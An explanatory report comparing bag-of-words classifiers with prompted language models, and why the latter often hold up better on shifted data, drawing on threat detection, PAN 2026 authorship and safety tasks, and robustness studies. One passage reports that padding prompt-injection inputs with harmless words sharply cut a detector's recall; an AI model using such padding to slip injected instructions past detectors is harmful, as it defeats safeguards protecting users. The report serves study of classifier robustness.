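# Why prompted foundation models generalise better than feature-based classifiers, and where that advantage fails

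## How feature-based classifiers and prompted models label a text

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories, as spam filters do with email and moderation software does with comments. To build a feature-based classifier, people label example texts and fit a statistical model to measurable properties of those texts, most often the words they contain. To use a prompted model, they describe the category in ordinary language to a large language model, supply the text, and take the model's answer as the label. The underlying network is also called a foundation model because it serves many tasks. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) dates the arrival of prompting to 2019. Before that, solving a classification problem generally meant labelling data and training a classifier on it.

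Both procedures end in a label, but they get there so differently that they tend to go wrong on different texts. One rule and four messages are enough to show how. The rule is *flag messages that threaten violence against a person*, and the messages are:

- the open threat: "I will kill you tonight."
- the workout message: "This workout is killing me."
- the bus message: "Drop the case. I know which bus your daughter takes."
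- the news report: "Police say the man texted his neighbour: I will kill you tonight."

A person applying the rule would flag the open threat and the bus message and let the other two through. Real examples of threatening texts are scarce. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) started from a collection of about 41,000 texts. More than half were hateful, but only 606 were labelled "threatening". A second corpus added 309 more threatening texts.

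### From word counts to a probability

Logistic regression, the usual starting point among feature-based classifiers, needs a fixed-length list of numbers, so each message must first be converted into one. *Feature extraction*, a manual page for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, describes how to do this with a bag-of-words representation. The software splits each training message into tokens (by default, words of at least two letters, so "I" is dropped), gives every distinct word its own column, and counts how often each word occurs in each message. Nearly all the columns are zero for any one message. For example, 10,000 short emails might use 100,000 distinct words in total, while a single email uses between 100 and 1,000.

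Raw counts give too much influence to words like "the", which turn up everywhere. TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, corrects for that. Term frequency is the count of the word in the message. Inverse document frequency grows as the word gets rarer in the training set:

idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here n is the number of training messages and df(t) is the number that contain the word t. The software multiplies the two quantities for each word, then scales the list so that the squares of its values add up to 1, which keeps long messages from outweighing short ones.

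Logistic regression then multiplies each value x by a weight w, adds everything up together with a constant b (the bias), and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A word with a large positive weight counts as evidence for a threat, and a word with a negative weight counts as evidence against one. Here is the open threat, with invented weights and an invented training set of 999 messages.

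| Word | Training messages with the word | TF-IDF | After scaling | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 9 | 5.61 | 0.744 | 4.0 | 2.98 |
| tonight | 49 | 4.00 | 0.530 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| will | 249 | 2.39 | 0.317 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| you | 399 | 1.92 | 0.254 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

The products add up to 3.73. Adding the bias of −2 gives 1.73, and the sigmoid of 1.73 is about 0.85. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier flags the message.

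The weights come from the labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* describes a procedure in which every weight starts at zero, so every message starts with a probability of 0.5. Training then goes through the labelled messages and after each one changes every weight by η(y − p)x, where y is 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. Suppose the open threat comes first and η is 0.1. The weight for "kill" rises from 0 to 0.037, and the weight for "tonight" rises to 0.027 because that word is also in the message. If the training set includes harmless messages about dinner tonight, they will bring the weight for "tonight" back down. Otherwise, "tonight" remains a spurious feature, a property that goes with the label in the training data but not in general.

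Notice that the rule itself appears nowhere in any of this. It enters only through the people who labelled the 999 messages.

The other three messages are harder to classify. Suppose that "killing" occurred in four training messages, mostly threats, and has a weight of 3.5, that "workout" never occurred, and that the remaining words have weights near zero. The software ignores words that were absent from training, so it ignores "workout", the one word that would tell a person whether the message is a threat. The message scores roughly 0.70, and the classifier flags it. The bus message contains no word with much weight, so its total stays close to the bias of −2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.12. The news report contains every word of the open threat, and the list of numbers does not record that those words are quoted, so the label depends on whether "police" and "texted" have negative weights.

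People have extended this scheme in many ways. Adding columns for pairs of neighbouring words recovers a little word order. In scikit-learn's example, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" get identical lists until the pair "is this" has a column. The simple baseline in *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, also counts sequences of three to five characters, which would let "kill" and "killing" share some evidence. Features can also be other properties of the text. Jurafsky and Martin's worked example for film reviews uses six features, including the number of first- and second-person pronouns, the presence of an exclamation mark and the logarithm of the review's length.

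O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, treats a keyword count as a linear model too, with a weight for each word. In a plain keyword list, a person sets the weights to 1 for words on the list and 0 for the rest. Boosted trees replace the weighted sum with a series of small decision trees. Each tree is a chain of tests such as "is the value for 'kill' above 0.3?", and the training procedure fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can therefore make "kill" count for less when "police" is also present, which a plain weighted sum can't do. But the input is the same. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) gives one set of up to 20,000 TF-IDF features to logistic regression, a random forest (many trees that vote) and 200 boosted trees, so all three lack any information that those features leave out.

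*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) describes TF-IDF with logistic regression as fully transparent, because anyone can inspect each word's weight, but limited to surface patterns of vocabulary.

### From an instruction to a next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To classify the bus message, we give the model a prompt with the instruction "Does this message threaten violence against a person? Answer Yes or No", followed by the message and the word "Answer:". We read the classification from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

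Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, spell out the bookkeeping. Several tokens can stand for one label, for instance because of capital letters, so they add those up and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Say the model gives "Yes" 0.60, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.24 and "no" 0.02, with the remaining 0.08 scattered over irrelevant tokens. (These numbers are invented too.) The label "yes" then has 0.66 out of 0.92, or about 0.72. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability:

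ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | instruction, text)

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses essentially this formula for classification without examples. Many users skip the probabilities and search the model's written answer for "yes" or "no". This is simpler and works with models whose owners don't expose token probabilities, but it discards the score.

A prompted model doesn't look up a weight for "bus" or "daughter", and the procedure uses no labelled threats, so the model's ability to connect the bus message with the word "threaten" must come from its earlier training. The first and largest stage of that training is pretraining, in which the model receives billions of tokens of running text and predicts each one from those before it. After each error, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the right token more likely. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence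 "The room wasn't just big it was ___" to show why this teaches more than spelling. To give "enormous" a high probability, a network needs something like a scale of sizes on which "enormous" lies beyond "big".

Pretraining alone doesn't produce a model that follows instructions. Jurafsky and Martin report that an early model, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation of the text, but it doesn't follow the instruction. Instruction tuning addresses this problem by training the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Some pairs are classification tasks, such as assigning a sentiment to "The show was a big disappointment", with "Negative" as the response. Developers usually add two more stages, one that trains the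 model towards responses people prefer and another that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics.

All those weights stay fixed during classification, but the user can change the prompt. One way is to add labelled examples between the instruction and the message. Prompting with such examples is called few-shot, and prompting without them is called zero-shot. The effect of the examples on the answer is called in-context learning, although the network learns nothing that lasts beyond the prompt. The model can also write out some reasoning after the message and before the label, which is called a chain of thought. In Guo and colleagues' notation, the model then produces a pair (z, y), where z is the reasoning and y is the label, so the label depends on both the reasoning and the message.

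The rule for a prompted model is easy to change. If the moderators decide that threats against pets count as well, they edit one sentence of the prompt, whereas the owner of a feature-based classifier has to find and label new examples and train it again. Proboszcz and Cichosz point out that prompting works only if somebody can state the criteria in words, or at least if the category names are meaningful. They also note that where labelled data are plentiful, conventional classifiers can often perform well with a tiny fraction of the computation.

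### Pretrained networks that learn from labels

Two intermediate designs use pretraining, as a prompted model does, and learn their decision rule from labelled examples, as logistic regression does.

The fine-tuned encoder is the older of the two. BERT, the best-known encoder, is a network pretrained to fill in hidden words. It turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of it, so "killing" gets different numbers after "workout" than in a threat. *Natural Language Processing Models for Robust Document Categorization* (2026) describes making a classifier by attaching an output layer for the task and training the extended network on labelled data. Fine-tuning works on generative language models too. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on threats using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,096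 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has nearly 17 million numbers, the correction has 65,536 with their settings. Language models fine-tuned this way belong with the fine-tuned encoders here, because labelled examples have set their decision rule.

As a language model processes the bus message, each layer produces a long list of intermediate values called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier, often plain logistic regression, that takes these values as input and leaves the network unchanged. The formula is again p = sigmoid(w·x + b), but x now contains activations instead of word counts. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) takes a similar approach, training logistic regression and boosted trees on sentence embeddings, which are vectors a pretrained network produces to summarise a whole text.

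| Classifier | What the decision works from | Pretrained network? | Where the decision rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based classifier | Word counts or other measured properties | No | Labelled examples |
| Fine-tuned encoder | The network's representation of the text, reshaped by training | Yes | Labelled examples |
| Activation probe | The network's activations, left as they are | Yes | Labelled examples |
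| Prompted model | The text together with an instruction | Yes | The instruction, plus any examples in the prompt |

The two approaches can be combined. Butler and colleagues, for example, have a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text and then train logistic regression on the answers. The result is a feature-based classifier whose features come from a prompted model.

### Scoring a classifier

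Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are threats, and a classifier flags 180 messages, 80 of which are threats. Its recall, the share of threats it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 100 out of 9,900, or about 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are threats, is 80 out of 180, or 44%. A moderator reviewing the flagged messages would therefore find more false alarms than threats, even though the false positive rate seems negligible.

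Accuracy is the share of all messages labelled correctly. The classifier above has an accuracy of 98.8%, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.0%. People who work with rare categories therefore prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. The classifier's F1 is 0.57. With several categories, macro-F1 averages the F1 of each one, so small categories count as much as large ones.

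All of these depend on the cut-off, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is of little use without graded scores, which a prompted model doesn't provide if it returns only "yes" or "no".

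Each of these figures also depends on the data used for testing. Nguyen and colleagues split each of their datasets at random, 90% for training and 10% for testing. Their test was therefore in-distribution, meaning that the test messages came from the same sources as the training messages. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it meets later, such as messages from another website, another year, or people who have worked out which words get their messages flagged. Measuring performance on such out-of-distribution data requires a separate collection. Baszta's developers tested their classifier on held-out messages from its own dataset and then on a Polish collection from elsewhere.

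## Why surface features stop working on new data

Word weights can stop working for two reasons. In the threat classifier, "tonight" got a positive weight because it happened to appear in a threat. If the moderators start using the classifier on a restaurant's inbox, "tonight" will turn up constantly but will nearly always be about dinner, so it will no longer go with the label. If they use the classifier on a Polish forum, the word will hardly ever occur, so its weight will hardly ever affect the score.

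### Words that stand in for the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that if a task really requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the label. They call such a task a competency problem. With two labels, the condition is

p(y = 1 | word i is present) = 0.5, for every word i.

In film reviews, for example, the word "amazing" can be sarcastic or negated, so competent readers don't judge a review by that word alone. On this view, all the information is in how words combine, and any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

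Real datasets look nothing like this, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. Imagine somebody collecting reviews from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a negative review containing "amazing" comes up, the collector throws it back with probability r and draws again. Nobody literally works this way. The model is a rough stand-in for the habits that shape a dataset, such as crowd workers echoing the wording of their instructions. For every positive review with "amazing" that gets through, only 1 − r negative ones do, so

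p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0, this is 50%. It rises to 60% if the collector discards a third of the negative reviews, and to 100% if the collector discards all of them.

To find such words in a real dataset, Gardner and colleagues test whether a word's lean towards a label is bigger than luck would explain:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of texts containing the word, p̂ is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share we'd expect if the word carried no information about the label. Suppose "amazing" occurs in 400 reviews, 60% of them positive, against an expected 50%. The numerator is 0.1, the denominator is √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, and z is 4. A word unrelated to the label would score that high by chance about once in 30,000 times.

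A z of 4 is weaker evidence when many words are tested. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so we should expect roughly one of them to reach a z of 4 by luck. Gardner and colleagues correct for this with a stricter threshold, a z of about 5. A word with a 60% lean would need to occur in about 615 texts to pass.

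Collecting more reviews in the same biased way makes the lean easier for a classifier to learn, because the lean stays the same while z grows with the square root of n. A 60% lean gives a z of 2 in 100 texts and 8 in 1,600. Small leans can also add up to a confident prediction. At 60%, each word multiplies the odds of a positive label by 1.5. If a text contains ten such words and the classifier treats them as independent evidence, the odds come to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

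Many words in SNLI appear disproportionately often with one label. Even common words such as "for" and "to" are associated with "neither". Gururangan and colleagues described the extreme cases in 2018 and called them annotation artefacts. Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, and negation had become a strong clue to a contradiction, even though the label is supposed to depend on both sentences.

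Pretrained networks also learn these associations between single words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, without context, to an encoder fine-tuned on SNLI. The average probability it assigned to "contradiction" was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. For "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), the gap was 14.7 points. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are unnatural, so this is evidence of what the network learned but only indirect evidence of how it handles whole sentences.

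### Pizza and "amazing"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, thinks we needn't worry about every one of these correlations. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive reviews. It's easy to imagine people who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine people for whom "amazing" is an insult. The words also differ in how they affect the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not.

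Eisenstein makes this precise with a small grammar for restaurant reviews. It produces positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is therefore (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.2, that share is 60%, and 400 pizza reviews give "pizza" the same z of 4 that "amazing" had. In a town that prefers sushi, where α is −0.2, only 40% of pizza reviews are positive. The weight that the classifier learned for "pizza" then usually pushes its total in the wrong direction, while the weight for "amazing" works as well as before.

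The test can also miss words that matter. If reviewers negate half of their adjectives, in positive and negative reviews alike, "delicious" will occur equally often in both and get a z near 0, even though swapping it for "disappointing" would still flip the label. Words can also correlate with labels when data collection is unbiased. In Eisenstein's grammar, all the words are uninformative only if several probabilities balance exactly, which becomes less likely as the grammar grows. Eisenstein concludes that not every correlation is harmful, and that telling harmful correlations from harmless ones takes knowledge of the subject.

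This account seems more useful for anyone who wants a working classifier. Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to label film reviews accurately. Their test is still a good way to list suspect words, which a person can then review, keeping "kill" and crossing out "tonight". But logistic regression doesn't include that review. It updates both weights by the same formula, and the labelled messages don't show which word is the reason for the label and which is a coincidence.

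A word that is related to the label for good reasons can still lead a classifier to the wrong answer, as "killing" did in the workout message. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck, a 2021 set of short test messages for hate-speech detectors, partly to expose this problem. Some of the messages quote hateful phrases to condemn them, and the detectors the team tested often flagged these messages as hateful.

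In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran a similar check on classifiers for prompt injection, which is text meant to slip its own instructions into a language model's input. They assembled 100 harmless prompts containing trigger words, on subjects such as database programming, security education, law and medicine. A TF-IDF classifier flagged 22% of them. A classifier built on MiniLM, a small pretrained network that turns a text into a single vector, flagged 43%. Activation probes flagged none, even though Alpman and Altun had trained them on one language model and transferred them to another.

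The prompts were synthetic, and with only 100 of them the 22% could easily be off by eight points in either direction. The comparison also didn't include a prompted model, and the probes learn from labels as the other classifiers do. So the result is evidence against these two ways of representing a text, but it doesn't show that an instruction would have done better. MiniLM's score suggests that using a pretrained network doesn't always fix the problem.

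The TF-IDF and MiniLM classifiers both had an AUROC of about 0.996 on new prompts from the collection they were trained on. On a separate collection of 116 prompts, TF-IDF fell to 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and MiniLM fell to 0.79. Alpman and Altun also padded prompts with 100 harmless words, which cut MiniLM's recall by 84 percentage points and the probes' by 3. In principle, padding could weaken TF-IDF too, because each harmless word added to a threat lowers the scaled value for "kill".

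### Features that vanish

A 2026 competition is an unusually clear example of features disappearing. PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks on analysing texts, asked teams to decide whether a person or a language model had written the solution to a problem. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes the winning entry and several earlier failed attempts.

All the training solutions were about mathematics, while 84% of the test solutions were about other subjects (64% business, 13% finance and 7% coding). According to the organisers' page, PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026), the test set also contained text from 18 language models, 14 of which had produced none of the training or validation data.

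Condrey began with the usual approach of extracting features and training boosted trees on them. To find out what had gone wrong, he computed a "fire rate" for each feature, the share of texts in which it takes a non-default value. The effect size below is the distance between the human and AI averages in the training data, measured in standard deviations.

| Feature | Fire rate in training | Fire rate in test | Effect size in training |
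|---|---|---|---|
| "Final Answer" marker | 93.6% | 0% | 2.12 |
| Reasoning tag | 99.3% | 0% | 1.89 |
| Text opens with "The" | 70.0% | about 5% | 1.54 |
| Answer in a LaTeX box | 99.0% | 29.3% | 0.91 |
| Yule's K (how repetitive the vocabulary is) | 100% | 100% | 0.61 |

The "Final Answer" marker came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, when it solved mathematical problems. The 93.6% is probably the share of AI-written training solutions that contained the marker, since it couldn't have separated the two groups so well if it had also appeared in nearly every human text. In this table, the better a feature separated the training texts, the less often it appeared in the test texts.

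If a marker never appears in the new data, it contributes nothing to a logistic regression, because x is 0 and the product w·x is therefore 0 however large the weight. A decision tree that splits on whether the marker is present sends every text down the "no" branch. During training that branch would have held mostly human solutions, so the tree treats a business report's lack of a mathematical formatting habit as a sign of human authorship. Language-model features like the yes-or-no questions of Butler and colleagues are less exposed to this problem, since a question can have an answer for any text.

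The trees scored a macro-F1 of 0.69 on the test, a large drop from either of the validation scores Condrey gives. Condrey's introduction reports 0.97, and a version with five dead features removed and seven vocabulary measures added scored 0.886.

The trees in the second version no longer had the dead features and still scored only 0.69. The vocabulary measures take a value on every text, yet they had raised the validation score by 0.172 and the test score by only 0.009. Condrey argues that robustness depends on whether a feature still fires on the new data. Judging by his results, firing appears necessary but far from sufficient. A feature can be present in every business report and still separate human from AI authors much less well there than in mathematics.

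### Why validation picks the wrong features

Developers normally guard against overfitting with a validation set, labelled texts that they hold back from training and use to compare versions of a classifier. This works well against quirks of individual training texts but doesn't help with quirks of the whole source, because the validation texts share them.

Suppose Condrey had compared two versions of the classifier, one with the "Final Answer" marker and one without. The version with the marker would score higher on more mathematics from the same models, so a developer following standard practice would keep it. Every later choice of features, settings or model likewise favours whatever best separates the classes in the original source, and a formatting habit of one model does that better than a modest difference in vocabulary. Condrey calls this the validation illusion.

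He suggests checking how a feature is defined. If the definition mentions a particular generator, output format or topic, the feature will probably stop working when the data change. The main advantage of this check is that it requires no test data. If unlabelled texts from the new source are available, measuring how often the feature fires on them is an easy second check, though it wouldn't have caught the vocabulary measures.

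Condrey overstates one part of the case when he writes that, in the competition's other subtask, on safety, the model with the best validation score had the worst test score. In his table, that model, a fine-tuned encoder called XLM-RoBERTa, fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the test. Two others had lower test scores. Boosted trees fell from 0.502 to 0.362, and a simple heuristic for spotting refusals fell from 0.624 to 0.350. TF-IDF with logistic regression came second in validation, with 0.793, and first of these four on the test, with 0.500. The validation scores were far too high, and the best model in validation was not the best on the test, but the ranking did not reverse.

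### What the prompted models scored

Condrey also gave the authorship task to prompted models, with no labelled examples in the prompt. The final system used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each solution separately, and the boosted trees decided the label only when the two disagreed. This system scored a macro-F1 of 0.85. Because two thirds of the test solutions were AI-written, a program that always answers "AI" would score 0.40. The table compares the system with Condrey's other attempts and some rival entries from the organisers' results.

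| System | Type | Macro-F1 on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Fine-tuned encoder (RoBERTa) | 0.55 |
| Condrey's boosted trees | Feature-based classifier, 30 features | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Qwen3-235B | Prompted models | 0.72 |
| TUKE-AI | Fine-tuned encoder (RoBERTa) | 0.75 |
| DUAN | Fine-tuned language model (Qwen3.5-2B) | 0.80 |
| Opus with Sonnet, trees breaking ties | Prompted models plus features | 0.85 |

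The main comparison, 0.85 for prompting against 0.69 for the trees, slightly overstates prompting's advantage. Two large open models, also prompted, beat the trees by only 0.03. Most of the gain came with the change to Opus and Sonnet, and Condrey doesn't know whether their agreement mattered or whether Opus is simply a better classifier. A language model with just two billion parameters, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.80, so learning from labels evidently didn't rule out a decent result on business texts. The two RoBERTa entries, at 0.55 and 0.75, also show that results depend heavily on how a team trains the same kind of network and prepares its input.

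The prompted models, Opus and Sonnet, both tended to answer "AI" on short solutions with little evidence, so they could agree on a wrong answer. Keeping only the answers on which two models agree does not remove errors caused by a shared bias.

The safety subtask, in which teams had to judge whether a model's written reasoning in response to a user's request was safe, was harder for every team. The training traces were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in a single language, while the test traces averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. The share of safe traces also fell, by PAN's counts, from 85% in training to 45% in the test set. That shift alone would hurt a logistic regression, whose constant b reflects how common each label was in training.

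Condrey's ensemble of five prompted models scored 0.55 here, above the feature-based classifiers (0.36 for the trees and 0.50 for TF-IDF) but slightly below the organisers' fine-tuned baseline (0.57). He did better by splitting the question in two. He used Claude Sonnet to judge whether the user's request was harmful, and more than 100 hand-written text patterns in 22 languages to check for signs of a refusal. A trace counted as safe if the request was harmless or the model had refused. This method scored 0.64, and combining it with further prompts raised the score to 0.66. Both scores come from combining prompting with surface features, namely the refusal patterns, which a person chose for their meaning. The winning team reached 0.75 with models built specifically for safety classification.

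All of this is one competitor's account of his own entries. The organisers' results confirm the final scores of 0.85 and 0.66, but the explanation that features vanished came only after the test results were in, and Condrey calls it a hypothesis. The drops alone also aren't enough to tell which method is more robust. Researchers compare systems by effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on the original data would predict.

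### Confident errors about human writing

Detectors of machine-written text also show how a shift can affect a classifier's cut-off. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine of the ten domains in the MAGE benchmark and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each domain in turn. The domains include news, reviews, stories and scientific writing. The same language models produced the machine-written texts throughout, so only the subject and style changed.

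The detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts from the unseen domains (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Of all its scores, 99.4% were below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69% of those confident classifications were correct. A teacher using such a detector on a new kind of assignment would accuse most of the students who had written their own work, even with a cautious cut-off of 0.95.

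Yet the average AUROC across the ten domains was 0.934, which most people would consider good. The two figures are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If human texts score 0.96 and machine texts score 0.99, the ranking is perfect, but every human text is still above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 0.98 would fix this invented example, but choosing that value requires labelled texts from the new domain. When Shen and colleagues set the cut-off to flag just 1% of human texts, the detector caught 58.8% of machine-written ones on average.

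Changing the benchmark reduced performance even more. At that 1% false positive rate, a detector trained on academic peer reviews had a recall of 99.9% on other peer reviews but only 3.4% on MAGE. Training on several benchmarks together helped somewhat but left a wide gap.

Like the boosted trees, RoBERTa learns its decision rule from labelled examples taken from particular sources. It is a pretrained encoder that represents words in context, so word counts don't explain its failure.

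### Features that carry over

Some surface features still work on new data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) trained a linear support vector machine classifier on 284 measurable properties of texts. These include part-of-speech frequencies, the emotional associations of words, and lexical richness (roughly, how varied the vocabulary is). The training texts came from an extended version of MAGE that covers ten domains and 30 language models.

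On held-out texts from the same sources as the training data, the feature-based classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.83. On four new domains, with machine-written texts from two models absent from training, it had 0.81. Longformer, a pretrained encoder fine-tuned on the same data, fell from 0.91 to 0.70, so classifiers with hand-made features do not always lose more performance on new data than pretrained models do.

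Three of the 284 features, the measures of lexical richness, account for nearly all of the classifier's performance on the new data. Removing them lowered its score there to 0.58, while using only them raised it to 0.89, so the other 281 features did net harm. On held-out texts from the original sources, however, using only the lexical richness features lowered macro-F1 from 0.83 to 0.78. A developer who tested only on those texts would therefore have kept all 284 features and scored eight points lower on the new data. This is another example of Condrey's validation illusion, from a different group with much broader training data.

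Condrey's vocabulary measures belong to the same family as these three features, but they added almost nothing on his test. The most likely reason is the training data. A classifier trained only on mathematics learns how varied human vocabulary is in mathematical solutions, and a business text may fall far outside that range regardless of who wrote it. A classifier trained on ten domains can place its decision boundary more accurately. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

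Even with broad training, results varied widely. When El Attar and colleagues left one domain and one family of language models out of training and tested on that pair, macro-F1 averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.43 for encyclopaedia-style passages to 0.81 for scientific writing. The AUROC was still 0.95, so the classifier usually ranked machine-written texts above human ones, but its cut-off was in the wrong place, as with Shen and colleagues' detector.

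## How much better prompted models hold up when the data change

At PAN 2026, Condrey's prompted system scored 0.85 on texts about unfamiliar subjects, while his boosted trees scored 0.69. Prompted models' scores may drop less when the data change, or prompted models may be better classifiers on any data and keep the same lead on the new texts. Distinguishing between these explanations requires scores from many models on both the old and the new data.

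### Distance from a line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two hypothetical image classifiers to illustrate the problem with judging robustness by accuracy on shifted data alone. The first scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, and the second scores 90% and 76%. By that measure the second is more robust, even though its accuracy fell by 14 points and the first's fell by 5.

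Comparing drops in accuracy isn't a good solution either, because a program that guesses at random on a balanced two-class task scores 50% on every dataset, so its accuracy never drops.

Taori and colleagues instead worked out how large a drop in accuracy is normal. They tested 204 image classifiers, 78 of them standard models with no special training for robustness. Among the standard models, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on shifted images very well, and for one shifted test set almost perfectly. Plotted against each other on the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the two accuracies fall close to a straight line. This scale stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 67%.

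The line gives an expected shifted accuracy for any original accuracy x:

β(x) = sigmoid(w · logit(x) + b)

Here w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. Effective robustness is the actual shifted accuracy minus this expected value:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy)

Language model researchers usually fit the line to fully fine-tuned models, so ρ measures how much better a model does on new data than a fine-tuned model with the same score on the original data would.

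All the numbers below are invented. Suppose several encoders fine-tuned on one forum's messages give a line with w = 0.6 and b = −0.2, and that half the messages in each test set are threats. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the original forum has a logit of 1.39. The line gives 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.2 = 0.63, and the sigmoid of 0.63 is about 65.3%, which is the classifier's predicted accuracy on the new data.

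| Classifier | Original forum | New forum, expected | New forum, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned encoder | 80% | 65.3% | 65% | −0.3 points |
| Large fine-tuned encoder | 90% | 75.4% | 76% | +0.6 points |
| Prompted model | 80% | 65.3% | 74% | +8.7 points |

The prompted model is by far the most robust, but the large encoder still labels more of the new forum's messages correctly, so it is the better choice for a moderator who cares only about correct labels.

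Because of cases like this, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a modification causes. The two measures can have opposite signs. On one set of video frames, image models trained to resist deliberately altered pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, because their accuracy fell less than expected but started much lower.

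### The evidence from question answering

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied this method to more than 350 language models. Their reference dataset was SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about passages from Wikipedia. The 15 other datasets drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, medical articles and school textbooks.

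Nearly all the fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend line, with no visible difference between architectures and little between sizes. Two training methods designed to increase robustness didn't lift models above the line, and neither did LoRA or similar methods. Zero-shot models and models given a few examples in the prompt were well above it.

Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-style models on small samples of SQuAD. As the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the models got better at SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. We'd expect this if each additional example teaches the model a bit more about SQuAD in particular.

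But the best model on SQuAD, which was fine-tuned, scored more than ten points higher there than the best model using examples in its prompt, and about the same on the other datasets. So prompting was more robust in this comparison but no more accurate on new data. Fine-tuning added points on SQuAD that didn't carry over, which lowered its robustness score. For someone with no labelled data, matching the best fine-tuned model on the other datasets would still be a good result.

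The pattern also varied by dataset. On new questions about Wikipedia, all the models did nearly as well as on SQuAD, so there was little room for prompting to help. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, only two of the larger prompted models had a robustness advantage.

Awadalla and colleagues' results support the general idea that training on labelled examples from one source makes a model less robust, but we can't use them to estimate how much a TF-IDF classifier's performance would drop. The task was question answering, where the answer is a phrase about a passage rather than one of a few fixed labels, and the score measures how many words it shares with the correct phrase. The comparison was also between prompting and fine-tuned networks, not classifiers that use word counts.

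### Inference and sentiment

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested the same idea on tasks closer to this report's subject. They used 14 datasets covering natural language inference (the SNLI task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the sentiment of reviews, and question answering.

A model that has never seen the word "cat" in SNLI's training data can't learn that "cat" tends to go with contradictions there. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected that models that need fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy, which they call more sample-efficient, might pick up fewer such associations and be more robust. They trained models on samples of different sizes, then compared the accuracy on shifted data of models that were equally accurate on the original data.

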